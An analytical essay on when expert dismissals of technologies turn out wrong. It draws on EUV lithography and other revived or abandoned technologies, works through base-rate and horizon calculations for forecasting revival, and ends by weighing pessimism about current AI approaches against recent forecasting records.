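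EUV won partly because engineers kept making measurable progress on its worst problems. Around 1990 the best mirrors of the required shape were accurate to about 8 nanometres, and by 2000 they were accurate to 0.3. Some of that progress came from outside the chip industry, because the company that made Kinoshita's mirrors had improved its methods while making corrective optics for the Hubble Space Telescope. The light source took longest, and in 2005 it produced about 10 of the roughly 115 watts required.

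EUV also promised to serve several generations of chips, an advantage ASML mentioned when it dropped electron projection in 2001. This advantage made EUV worth a great deal of money to Intel. When the US government stopped funding EUV research in the 1990s, Intel and its partners committed $250 million to continue it. Solid State Technology said at the time that the option would otherwise have disappeared. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC promised ASML another $6 billion. Nobody knows how the rival technologies would have fared with as much support, though IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray by 1994.

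The doubters were right about EUV's timing and price. Its developers planned to deliver production machines in late 2005 at about $15 million each. The early machine that ASML shipped in 2010 cost $120 million. A 2005 prediction that EUV would not reach mass production within ten years would have been correct.

One success in four is not a base rate for dismissed technologies, because the four were competing for the same job. Diefendorff doubted that the industry could afford to support two such different systems, so at least two of the four were likely to fail however good they were.

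### The limits of optical lithography

Optical lithography, the technology that all four were meant to replace, also had critics, who predicted from 1977 onwards that it was about to reach its limit. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994), an early version of a study published the following year, traces these predictions. The economist Rebecca Henderson interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry and worked out what the forecasters had assumed.

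Their calculation began with the formula for *R*, taking *k*₁ as 1. They also had to consider depth of focus, the distance over which the image stays sharp:

*D* = *k*₂λ / NA²

with *k*₂ equal to 0.5. Chipmakers wanted *D* to be at least three times *R*. Dividing one formula by the other gives *D*/*R* = 0.5/NA, so NA could not exceed about 0.167. The shortest wavelength that seemed practical was 240 nanometres, or 0.24 microns. The smallest possible feature was therefore 0.24 ÷ 0.167, or about 1.44 microns.

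The formulas were correct, but most of the numbers used in them reflected what engineers could do at the time. Nikon and Canon made much larger lenses than the forecasters had thought possible. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus no greater than the feature size, which allowed an NA of 0.5. Better resists and tighter control brought *k*₁ down to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. With NA and *k*₁ both at 0.5, the same wavelength can print features of 0.24 microns, one-sixth of the supposed limit.

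By 1994 the experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 microns, which implied that optical lithography had three or four years left at the leading edge. That forecast was wrong too. The Semiconductor Industry Association's 2001 roadmap predicted that optical methods would be unable to make the 45-nanometre generation of chips, and its 2003 roadmap moved the limit to the 32-nanometre generation. In January 2004 industry leaders chose to put a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Lithography Shootout Leaves One Technology Standing* (2004), which let them print finer features with the same light. Optical machines can now make even 7-nanometre chips, though ASML estimates that this takes 34 lithography steps, compared with nine using EUV.

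These mistakes also hurt the companies that had bet on optical lithography's decline. The first X-ray machines were designed to print features of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 a replacement for optical machines had to print 0.1-micron features. According to the trade blog SemiWiki, X-ray lithography was based mainly on the false assumption that optical methods could not print features smaller than 0.25 microns.

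Henderson studied a single technology, so her work can't show how often predicted limits fail. She also points out that such predictions can be self-fulfilling, because a company that expects a technology to reach its limit will invest in something else. Her most useful lesson is to ask which numbers in an argument from physics are fixed by physics. The 1977 calculation used formulas from physics, but the limit of 0.167 came from chipmakers' habits and the lenses available at the time.

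### Many routes and uncertain dates

Gwern Branwen's *Technology Forecasting* offers a general explanation for mistakes like these. It argues that a critic has to rule out every way a technology could succeed. Critics tend instead to treat a project as a chain in which every step must work, and they stop once they find a weak step, which engineers can often replace or avoid. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, simultaneously pursued several methods of making the explosive material, and needed only one of them to work, though each faced formidable obstacles.

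If a goal has five independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A critic who correctly gives each route a 90% chance of failure would therefore be badly wrong to give the goal the same chance of failure. If all five routes also depend on a single step with a 30% chance of success, the goal's chance of success drops to about 12%. A shared bottleneck can therefore justify pessimism, as with iterated embryo selection.

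This argument supports optimism about the goal but not about any particular approach to it. In the example, each route still has only a 10% chance, however many others there are. If the routes compete for the same customers, adding more can make each one less likely to win. Someone who backed X-ray lithography in 1990 because "there are many ways to make smaller chips" was right that chips would shrink but still lost the money. A funder who cares only about the goal can spread its money over several routes, but for a company that has chosen one, the others are little reason for confidence.

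It can be hard to separate a technology's goal from the approach taken to reach it. Researchers first called EUV "soft X-ray projection lithography" and adopted the new name in 1993, partly to distance it from proximity X-ray printing. Proximity printing never recovered, but if "X-ray lithography" also covers EUV, then X-ray lithography eventually succeeded, and the people who dismissed it because of its masks had ruled out only one version.

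Branwen also argues, in *Timing Technology*, that forecasters are often right about what will come but wrong about when. The essay looks back at a 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab, whose members expected something close to today's smartphones and broadband. Branwen finds their predictions remarkably accurate, yet few of the members got rich, because other people built the products at the right moment. A videophone shown at the 1964 World's Fair in New York later failed and became a standard example of technologists misjudging what people want, but by 2012 Branwen's aunt was making video calls on her phone.

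A technology's bad reputation can also outlast the obstacle that caused it. Palmer Luckey, who founded the virtual reality company Oculus, said someone could have built his headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, but nobody was paying attention. Branwen recommends revisiting old failures when conditions change. Anyone who hears that a technology is dead could therefore also ask when somebody last tried it with current parts.

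The claim that forecasters usually get the "what" right is weaker. Branwen judged the Media Lab's predictions by reading the book, without a fixed scoring rule, and the other examples are mostly ideas that eventually worked. When researchers scored the RAND experts' predictions, most had not come true. "It will come eventually" is also impossible to refute, so it deserves no more credit in a tally than an undated "never".

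### Five possible signs

These arguments and the earlier cases suggest five signs that a dismissal might be wrong:

- **Physics allows it.** The critics' objection is an engineering obstacle or a cost, and no law of nature forbids the technology.
- **Another version.** The objection leaves some known version of the technology untouched.
- **A complement is improving.** Something the technology lacks is getting better for other reasons.
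- **Measurable progress.** After the dismissal, a group still working on the technology makes measurable progress on a problem the critics named.
- **Rival interests.** Leading critics work on or support a competing approach.

The table shows how the signs fit six revivals, including EUV, and ten technologies that were not revived, including the three that lost to EUV. The entries are judgements made with hindsight, and a reader could dispute several. "No" can also mean there is no good evidence either way.

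| Technology | Physics allows it | Another version | Complement improving | Measurable progress | Rival interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Revived** | | | | | |
| Neural networks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gallium nitride LEDs | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| mRNA medicines | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gene therapy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| KRAS drugs | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
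| EUV | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Stayed dead** | | | | | |
| Cold fusion | No | No | No | No | No |
| Rigid airships | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Bubble memory | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Josephson computers | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Fifth Generation | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cyc | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Proximity X-ray | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
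| Electron projection | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ion projection | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Exceptions** | **9** | **4** | **4** | **2** | **6** |

A technology counts as an exception to a sign if it revived without showing the sign, or showed the sign but stayed dead. Six of the 16 technologies revived, so predicting that all of them would stay dead would be wrong six times. A sign is therefore useful here only if it has fewer than six exceptions.

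The fact that physics allows a technology isn't enough to show that experts are wrong to dismiss it. Nearly everything on the list was physically possible, including nine of the ten failures. The laws of physics more often make a technology slow or expensive than impossible. The repulsion between electrons and the absorption of EUV light are both unavoidable, but engineers found an affordable way to manage only the absorption. A real conflict with physics is still a strong reason for doubt, as with cold fusion, provided that the critic has used the right numbers.

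Cost objections are harder to classify, because a high price matters only relative to what buyers will pay. Solid State Technology's *Will lithography keep up with demand?* estimated that having EUV ready by 2005 would cost roughly $10 billion. That objection was reasonable, but chipmakers eventually decided finer circuits were worth the expense. Buyers of bubble memory, by contrast, had cheaper ways to store data.

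The "another version" sign was present in only two cases, neural networks and gene therapy, and both technologies revived. In both, critics had good evidence against the version they had studied, but people then applied the verdict to the whole field. Four other technologies revived without the sign. Gallium nitride shows why its absence proves little, since the objection covered every known version but did not hold for a new alloy.

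Improvement in a complementary technology, as a sign that a dismissal will fail, also has four exceptions. Neural networks got cheap chips, mRNA got fatty particles and EUV got better mirrors, but gallium nitride, gene therapy and KRAS drugs recovered mainly through work on the technology itself. The fourth exception is the Fifth Generation project, where the sign was misleading because the planners got the extra computing power they needed, but so did the makers of ordinary workstations. It therefore matters whether the complement helps the dismissed technology more than its rivals.

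Measurable progress on a technology's main obstacle is the sign with the fewest exceptions, though that is partly because the technology can't revive until somebody overcomes it. In these cases, the progress was visible years before the revival. Researchers grew clear gallium nitride crystals seven years before the bright blue LED, and found the hidden pocket on KRAS eight years before the first approved drug. The gap was 15 years for mRNA and 26 for neural networks, counting from the 1986 work on backpropagation to AlexNet. A forecaster who saw no such progress would have had some reason to rule out a revival within about five years, but not within thirty, since KRAS went about three decades without a way to attack it directly.

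The progress also has to be on the problem that matters most. Cyc has a "No" because its growing stock of rules never enabled it to learn by reading. Electron projection is harder to judge. Its developers reported advances in several areas, including beam blur and wafer heating, but the machines never became fast enough to compete. Few observers in 2000 could have been sure that speed was the problem its engineers would fail to solve.

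A critic's stake in a rival technology is a good reason to check the argument, but it gave observers almost no indication of whether the dismissal was right. Every candidate in the lithography contest had corporate backers, among them IBM for X-ray, Siemens for ion beams, Lucent for SCALPEL and Intel for EUV. Solid State Technology's *EUCLIDES* describes how EUV's European supporters criticised the speed of electron and ion projection and the masks that X-ray required. They had an obvious motive, but all three technologies did fail. Minsky and Papert also had a stake in a rival, and they were wrong about multilayer networks.

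### Trying the signs on new cases

These counts make the signs look more reliable than they are. The signs came from these same cases, so they should fit them fairly well. People who know that a technology revived also remember signs of progress more easily.

A sign can also fit the cases well by chance. If someone invented 20 worthless signs and tossed a coin to assign each a "yes" or "no" in each of the 16 cases, any one sign would have about a 4% chance of four or fewer exceptions, but the chance that at least one of the 20 would do so is about 54%. The chance that at least one would have two or fewer exceptions is only about 4%. Measurable progress is therefore the most promising of the five signs, but hindsight is still a problem.

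VerWey uses the history of EUV to propose thresholds for spotting an important new technology early, such as at least 50 publications a year for five years and more than $100 million of investment. But he doesn't apply them to X-ray or electron projection, which also attracted large research programmes, so we can't tell whether the thresholds distinguish technologies that succeed from those that fail. EUV averaged about 15 publications a year between 1989 and 1993, well below the threshold. Its annual publications also fell steeply after about 2006, when it was still more than a decade from mass production.

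A proper test would use technologies whose fate is still unknown, such as fusion power, supersonic passenger flight and the new superconducting chips. Researchers could record now what critics say about each, whether any known version avoids the objection, and how much progress has been made on the main obstacle in the past five years. They would also need to include less famous projects and publish their entries before the outcomes are known. For past cases, they could give assessors only documents from before the outcome, with the names removed where possible. Until someone does this, the signs are more useful for choosing what to ask about a dismissal than for deciding whether it is wrong.

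## How can a forecaster turn a dismissal into a probability?

A funder who hears that an approach is a dead end still has to decide whether to fund it, and a rough probability that it will work would help. One way to estimate this is to start from a base rate, adjust it for the dismissal and the time horizon, and then use the result to estimate the probability that the goal itself will be reached.

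The imaginary self-healing glass can serve as an example again. Several laboratories have tried to make it with resin capsules, progress has stopped, and a chemist has now called the capsules a dead end. The calculation needs these inputs:

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---:|---|
| Stalled technologies that eventually revive | 40% | Measured roughly, on a different group |
| Share of revivals that experts had dismissed | 60% | Assumed |
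| Share of failures that experts had dismissed | 90% | Assumed |
| Median wait among those that revive | 20 years | Assumed |
| Yearly chance among those that will revive | Constant | Assumed |
| Horizon | 5 years | The forecaster's choice |
| Approaches to the goal | 10, all independent | Assumed |

### The base rate and the dismissal

The 40% is The Economist's estimate for technologies in Gartner's trough. Using it here assumes that 40% is the share that will eventually recover, not just the share that had recovered by 2024, and that resin capsules resemble the technologies on Gartner's charts.

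If no group fits well, a forecaster can combine several. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson took rates from four groups, including ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build, and weighted them by relevance. Even within the group Davidson thought most relevant, estimates of the chance of success in the first year ranged from 1 in 300 to 1 in 50.

The second step is to adjust a stalled technology's chance of revival to account for the dismissal. Out of 100 stalled technologies, 40 revive and 60 do not. Experts had dismissed 24 of the 40 and 54 of the 60, or 78 in total. Since 24 of those 78 revive, a dismissed technology has a 31% chance of reviving.

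Odds give the same answer. The odds of revival start at 40 to 60, or 0.67. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a dismissal if the technology will revive, divided by its probability if it won't:

0.6 ÷ 0.9 = 0.67

Multiplying the two gives new odds of 0.44, and 0.44 ÷ 1.44 is 31%.

The dismissal lowers the estimate by only nine points because experts dismiss most stalled technologies, including most of those that revive. If they dismissed 95% of revivals and 98% of failures, the estimate would fall only from 40% to 39%. A rarer kind of dismissal can be much stronger evidence. If critics had published a detailed argument from physics against 5% of revivals and 30% of failures, the ratio would be one-sixth, and such an argument would lower the estimate from 40% to 10%. A forecaster can account for other evidence, such as progress on the main obstacle, by multiplying the odds by a further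 ratio.

A forecaster can easily count the same pessimism twice. If experts had dismissed every technology on the list used for the base rate, that rate already includes the effect of dismissal, and the forecaster should skip the second step. Applying the ratio twice in this example would wrongly give 23%. A list that mixes dismissed and undismissed technologies is fine, provided that the 60% and 90% describe the technologies on that list. A second expert who only repeats the first one's argument adds no further evidence.

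### The horizon

Most of that 31% lies well beyond the next five years. Let *p* be the chance of eventual revival and *m* the median wait among technologies that revive. If those technologies have a constant yearly chance, half of them revive in the first *m* years, half of the rest in the next *m* years, and so on. The chance of revival within *t* years is

*p* × (1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*))

For five years this is 0.308 × (1 − 2^(−5/20)), or about 5%. It is 9% for ten years and 20% for thirty.

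The estimate should fall if nothing happens. Out of 1,000 dismissed technologies, 308 will revive at some point, and 90 of them do so in the first ten years. That leaves 910, of which 218 will still revive, so the eventual chance for any one of them is 24%. In general, after *T* quiet years it is

*p* × 2^(−*T*/*m*) ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p* × 2^(−*T*/*m*)]

The chance of revival in the five years after that is 3.8%.

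Medical statisticians use the same structure, called a mixture cure model, for diseases in which some patients relapse and others never will. *Dynamic Prediction in Mixture Cure Models* (Cipriani, Alfò and Signorelli, 2025) uses the second formula in a method for updating a patient's outlook.

Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, explain that these models can't separate "never" from "not yet" without long follow-up. In their leukaemia trial example, the share of patients alive and free of relapse had levelled off after seven years, which suggests that some were cured. When they cut the same data off at one year, the curve was still falling. One test they describe takes the share of eventual relapsers who have not yet relapsed and divides it by the share of all patients who have not relapsed. The result must be below 0.05. If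 40% of stalled technologies revived, with a median wait of 20 years, researchers would have to follow technologies for about a century to pass that test, whereas Gartner's charts cover about thirty years.

The 40% and the 20 years are inconsistent for Gartner's own technologies. If these had entered the trough at a steady rate from 1995 to 2024, with a median wait of 20 years, only about 37% could have recovered by 2024, even if all of them eventually would. They probably recovered faster, which is plausible for software. The 5% therefore illustrates the method and is not an estimate for Gartner's technologies.

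A 20-year wait may be too short for other fields. The four medical and materials revivals described earlier took between 18 and about 40 years. Business Standard (2017) reports on a British review of 14 innovations, which took an average of 39 years to go from invention to widespread commercial use. But both groups include only successes, and the 39 years are measured from invention, not from a stall.

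Mathematical conjectures can test the assumption of a constant yearly chance, because their dates are usually clear. Hisano and Sornette studied 144 conjectures, 60 of them settled, in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012). A constant chance of 1% a year fitted the data, but so did other patterns, and the number of mathematicians had grown over the period. Bergal found a half-life of 117 years, or a chance of about 0.6% a year, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, but warned that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it.

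Rates like these can change suddenly. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how AI models began solving problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had left behind, including one unsolved since 1946. Nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from earlier solution times.

The chance can also appear to fall when it hasn't. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, reports that the longer a paper has been deeply neglected, the less likely it is to be rediscovered. Each paper's chance might really shrink with time, but the same pattern would appear if some papers had a constant chance and the rest had none. Papers with a chance would gradually be rediscovered, so those still neglected would increasingly be the ones with none.

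Counting effort instead of years deals with part of this problem. Davidson found that measuring progress by researchers' work or computing power, both of which were growing quickly, multiplied a forecast for AI by two to four. For stalled technologies, effort often shrinks, which lowers the forecast. If support for resin capsules falls to a quarter of its earlier level and progress slows in proportion, five years of work count as 15 months, and the chance of revival drops from 4.9% to 1.3%.

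People find this kind of updating hard. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, gave 61 students problems such as this one: a letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and is equally likely to be in any of them. After seven drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to one in three, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to one in three. No student gave a fully correct set of numbers. Similarly, when researchers test a short list of materials, each failure makes the next candidate more likely to work but makes it less likely that anything on the list will. The formulas above suit a search without such a list, where each failure lowers both chances.

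A forecaster with no base rate could try a rule from Sevilla and Erdil's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (2022). Under this rule, after *T* years without a success, the chance of none in the next *t* years is 1 ÷ (1 + *t*/*T*). After ten years without a success, the chance of success in the next five is 33%, nearly nine times the 3.8% above. The rule is a poor guide to stalled technologies because it assumes success will eventually come and because, as Sevilla and Erdil warn, it is too optimistic when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

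### From one approach to the goal

Resin capsules are only one way to make self-healing glass. If ten independent approaches each have a 4.9% chance of working within five years, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.951¹⁰, or about 39%. Any other approaches that never stalled would raise that chance further.

Shared obstacles lower this figure even when each approach's chance stays the same. Suppose all ten need a cheap coating that doesn't exist yet, and there is a 20% chance that somebody invents it in time. For each approach to have a 4.9% chance overall, it must have a 24.5% chance once the coating exists. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 0.2 × (1 − 0.755¹⁰), or 19%. The Center for Global Development points out that vaccines in development are linked in this way, because they depend on some of the same science, funding, factories and markets.

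### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Ever revives | Within 5 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 31% | 4.9% | 20% |
| Base rate of 20% | 14% | 2.3% | 9% |
| Base rate of 60% | 50% | 8.0% | 32% |
| Likelihood ratio of one-third | 18% | 2.9% | 12% |
| Likelihood ratio of 1 (the dismissal is no evidence) | 40% | 6.4% | 26% |
| Median wait of 10 years | 31% | 9.0% | 27% |
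| Median wait of 40 years | 31% | 2.6% | 12% |

The base rate and the median wait matter about equally in a five-year forecast, but the base rate matters most over thirty years. The likelihood ratio, the only input that reflects the experts' judgement, has less effect than the base rate over either period. A forecaster with limited time would therefore do better to look for a closer comparison group than to argue over how far to trust the critics, unless the critics have an unusually specific objection.

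Changing all three inputs together gives a probability anywhere from 0.6% to 18% for the next five years, so "about 5%" means only that a revival is unlikely but not negligible. Changing the horizon alone moves the answer from 5% to 20%, but the forecaster can at least state the horizon exactly.

### Betting on an approach and relying on it

A 5% chance of success can justify a small research bet, but not a plan that depends on success. Suppose a glassmaker could test resin capsules properly for $1 million, and success within five years would be worth $50 million. The test will probably fail, but its average return is 0.049 × $50 million, or about $2.5 million, so it is worth paying for if the company can afford to lose the $1 million. At these odds, a test breaks even on average when success is worth about 20 times what the test costs.

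An architect might instead design a tower with windows that nobody can replace, assuming that self-healing glass will be ready in five years. If the design needs resin capsules, it has a 95% chance of failing. If it can use any of the ten approaches, it still has a 61% chance of failing. Even if the glassmaker and the architect agree on every probability, the glassmaker should run the test and the architect should order ordinary windows.

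Testing several approaches improves the odds that at least one succeeds. Testing ten independent approaches at $1 million each gives a 39% chance of at least one success, compared with 5% for a single test. If all ten need the same missing coating, the chance drops to 19%, and some of the money might be better spent on the coating. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for choosing such a mix of COVID-19 vaccine candidates.

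A funder can also pay in stages, because a cheap early test can make an unlikely project worth trying. If success were worth only $15 million, the glassmaker's test would lose about $270,000 on average. But the company could begin with a $200,000 pilot that 80% of workable approaches would pass and only 20% of unworkable ones. A pass would raise the chance of success from 4.9% to 17%, and a failure would cut it to about 1%. If the company spent the other $800,000 only after a pass, it would gain about $200,000 on average. These figures are invented.

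It is less obvious when to stop. Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, model a researcher choosing among several projects, of which at most one can work. In their model, a search worth starting is worth continuing until it succeeds, which may never happen. The desk example shows one way persistence can make sense, because if the first drawer was worth opening, the next is a better bet. For resin capsules, though, the chance of success over the next five years falls from 4.9% to 3.8% after ten quiet years, so a bet that was only just worth making at the start would no longer be worth it.

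Stopping need not be permanent, though. *Timing Technology* warns against putting too much money into an idea early on and then too little later, when it may finally be practical. It suggests retrying failed ideas at growing intervals, such as after 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 years, or whenever the price of computing has fallen tenfold. This limits the losses if the idea is bad. For resin capsules, the equivalent might be a small test each time a clearer resin comes onto the market.

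## How much weight does pessimism about current AI approaches deserve?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, published a survey about the future of AI research. According to the technology news site The Decoder, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person can. Scaling up means using more data and computing power without changing the basic method.

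The AAAI (2025) survey is a better guide to academic opinion than to opinion across the whole field. It received 475 responses, 67% of them from people who worked mainly in academia and 19% from corporate researchers. About a fifth of respondents were students. Only a little over half of respondents chose to answer the questions on reasoning, so the 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people.

Academics may be more sceptical than the people who build the leading models. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found this divide when they asked 25 leading researchers whether AI could rapidly improve itself. Company researchers have a financial interest in the current approach, but they also see new results first. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys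 of AI researchers may include too many optimists, presumably because people tend to join fields they expect to succeed.

As reported, the question includes no deadline and no definition of "current" methods. So even a long run of failures couldn't fully confirm the majority's view, though a success would refute it.

### The critics' arguments

The best-known critic is Yann LeCun, who built the convolutional neural network, the design behind AlexNet, in the late 1980s. After 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he left to start a company called AMI and reportedly raised $1 billion for it. In a July talk reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun said that large language models would not lead to real intelligence. These models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. LeCun grants that they are useful and handle sequences of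 symbols well, but he thinks a four-year-old has learned more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot has from all the text online.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds. People born blind come to understand the physical world, though they take in far less data than sighted people do. In the chapter he led on AI with physical bodies for AAAI's report, Alan Mackworth argues that passively watching video can't teach a system how to act. If he is right, a system that only watched would have some of the same trouble as one that only read.

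In lectures since 2023, LeCun has also argued that a language model's mistakes accumulate as it writes. Suppose each token, or piece of a word, has a chance *e* of sending the answer irretrievably off course. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is then

(1 − *e*)^*n*

If *e*, the chance of an error in each token, is one in 1,000, the chance of an error-free answer is 37% for 1,000 tokens but only about one in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. Models can now check their work, run tests and start again, so the formula no longer describes how they handle long tasks.

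Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, thinks language models learn how people use words without learning the ideas behind them. *On Gary Marcus*, an essay by a former admirer, quotes him calling GPT-2, an early language model, "a model of word usage, not a model of ideas". Marcus expects such systems to keep inventing facts and failing in unfamiliar situations, and he wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) says investors had put about half a trillion dollars into scaling without producing AGI. *On Gary Marcus* counters his view of GPT-2 by suggesting that a word's meaning may be nothing more than how people use it. It also argues that GPT-2's errors were misuses of words, which training directly penalises, so better training should reduce them.

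François Chollet, a former Google researcher, bases his criticism on the argument, made in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. A program that has practised on a million similar problems may therefore be very skilled but not very intelligent. Chollet designed a test called ARC, made of coloured-grid puzzles, each with its own rule that the solver must work out from a few examples. Early language models scored close to zero. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% with much more computing power. Chollet called this a real breakthrough but said o3 wasn't AGI. He thought it had succeeded by searching for a solution to each puzzle, which earlier language models did not do.

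Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a more limited claim in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Developers can let a model make millions of attempts at a formal proof or a program and reward the ones that work, because a computer can check the proof or run the program's tests. It can't check in the same way whether a research question was worth asking. Kapoor and his colleagues also think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on its capabilities. They aren't dismissing language models, and their claims could be true even if the models eventually reach AGI.

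### A forecast of a stall

Language models haven't stalled. One example is their progress on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 41% at the end of 2025. By September 2026 it was 94%, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

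Critics of current AI approaches are predicting a stall, so the recovery rates for technologies that had already stalled are little help in judging whether they are right. A closer comparison is with experts who said that a steadily improving technology was about to reach its limit. Such predictions failed repeatedly for optical lithography, and experts also underestimated how far the cost of solar and wind power would fall. This is a reason to be sceptical of claims that language models are about to stop improving.

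The record of mistaken dismissals is a weaker reason to expect current AI approaches to reach AGI than to expect them to keep improving. Optical lithography improved for decades longer than its critics expected, but chipmakers still turned to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography for the finest circuits. Rising test scores show progress towards AGI only if the tests measure the abilities that current approaches lack.

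### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have mostly been too pessimistic about AI progress in recent years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made predictions about AI, climate, weapons and disease. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI tests, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

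The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Their low expectations for AI therefore didn't come from general gloom about technology. The contrast resembles the one in Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, which did much better on computers than on anything else.

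AI Impacts, a research project, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352, 738, 2,778 and 1,580 respondents. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey* recounts that the 2016 survey estimated a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2061, and that the 2022 survey estimated the same chance by 2060. A year later, the estimated date was 2047.

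These dates depend heavily on the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 survey, gives 2116 as the 50% date for machines being able to do every occupation. That is 69 years later than the date for machines outperforming people at every task, even though a machine that did so could presumably do every job. The AAAI result might also have been quite different if the question had been about tasks instead of AGI.

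Todd, a writer on AI and careers, compared forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Some of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025. The table also includes Epoch AI's results from an open survey of 421 people, which Dean and Lifland helped to run around the end of 2024 (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025).

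| What was forecast | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Open survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on OSWorld, a test of computer use, end of 2025 | Open survey | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd, higher than most of the panel | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time | Most forecasters | End of 2026 | April 2026 |
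| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

The most striking row is the last, on the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize. AI seems to have solved one of them, about the equations that describe the flow of fluids, within two years of a survey in which the median forecast for such a result was about thirty years. If the yearly chance were constant, that median would imply only about a 4% chance of success in the first 21 months. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a less pessimistic forecast. Its median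 expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. But the panel gave only 10% for 2027, and Todd gave 7%.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that experts did better, and that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Developments that the leaders predicted would take six months took between six and 18. But Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and was also one of the forecasters. Most of the errors may also have the same cause. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and many forecasters did not expect the faster pace to last, so a dozen wrong forecasts may amount to only one or two independent mistakes.

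The review's timing also makes forecasters look too cautious. Todd could already count an end-of-2026 forecast as too slow if AI had passed it by October, but could not yet count one as too fast. Todd may have been too fast in forecasting that the leading AI companies' revenue would reach a rate of $225 billion a year by the end of 2026. Early scoring had the opposite effect on Rodney Brooks's predictions, making his doubts look sound.

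Not all forecasters were too cautious. The median respondent to the open survey was almost exactly right about FrontierMath in 2025, although the same survey underestimated the score on a test of hacking skills by 20 percentage points. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output so far. Optimistic predictions about technology have also often been wrong. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Dan Luu recalls a 2022 review that found futurists' predictions, including Ray Kurzweil's, generally wrong.

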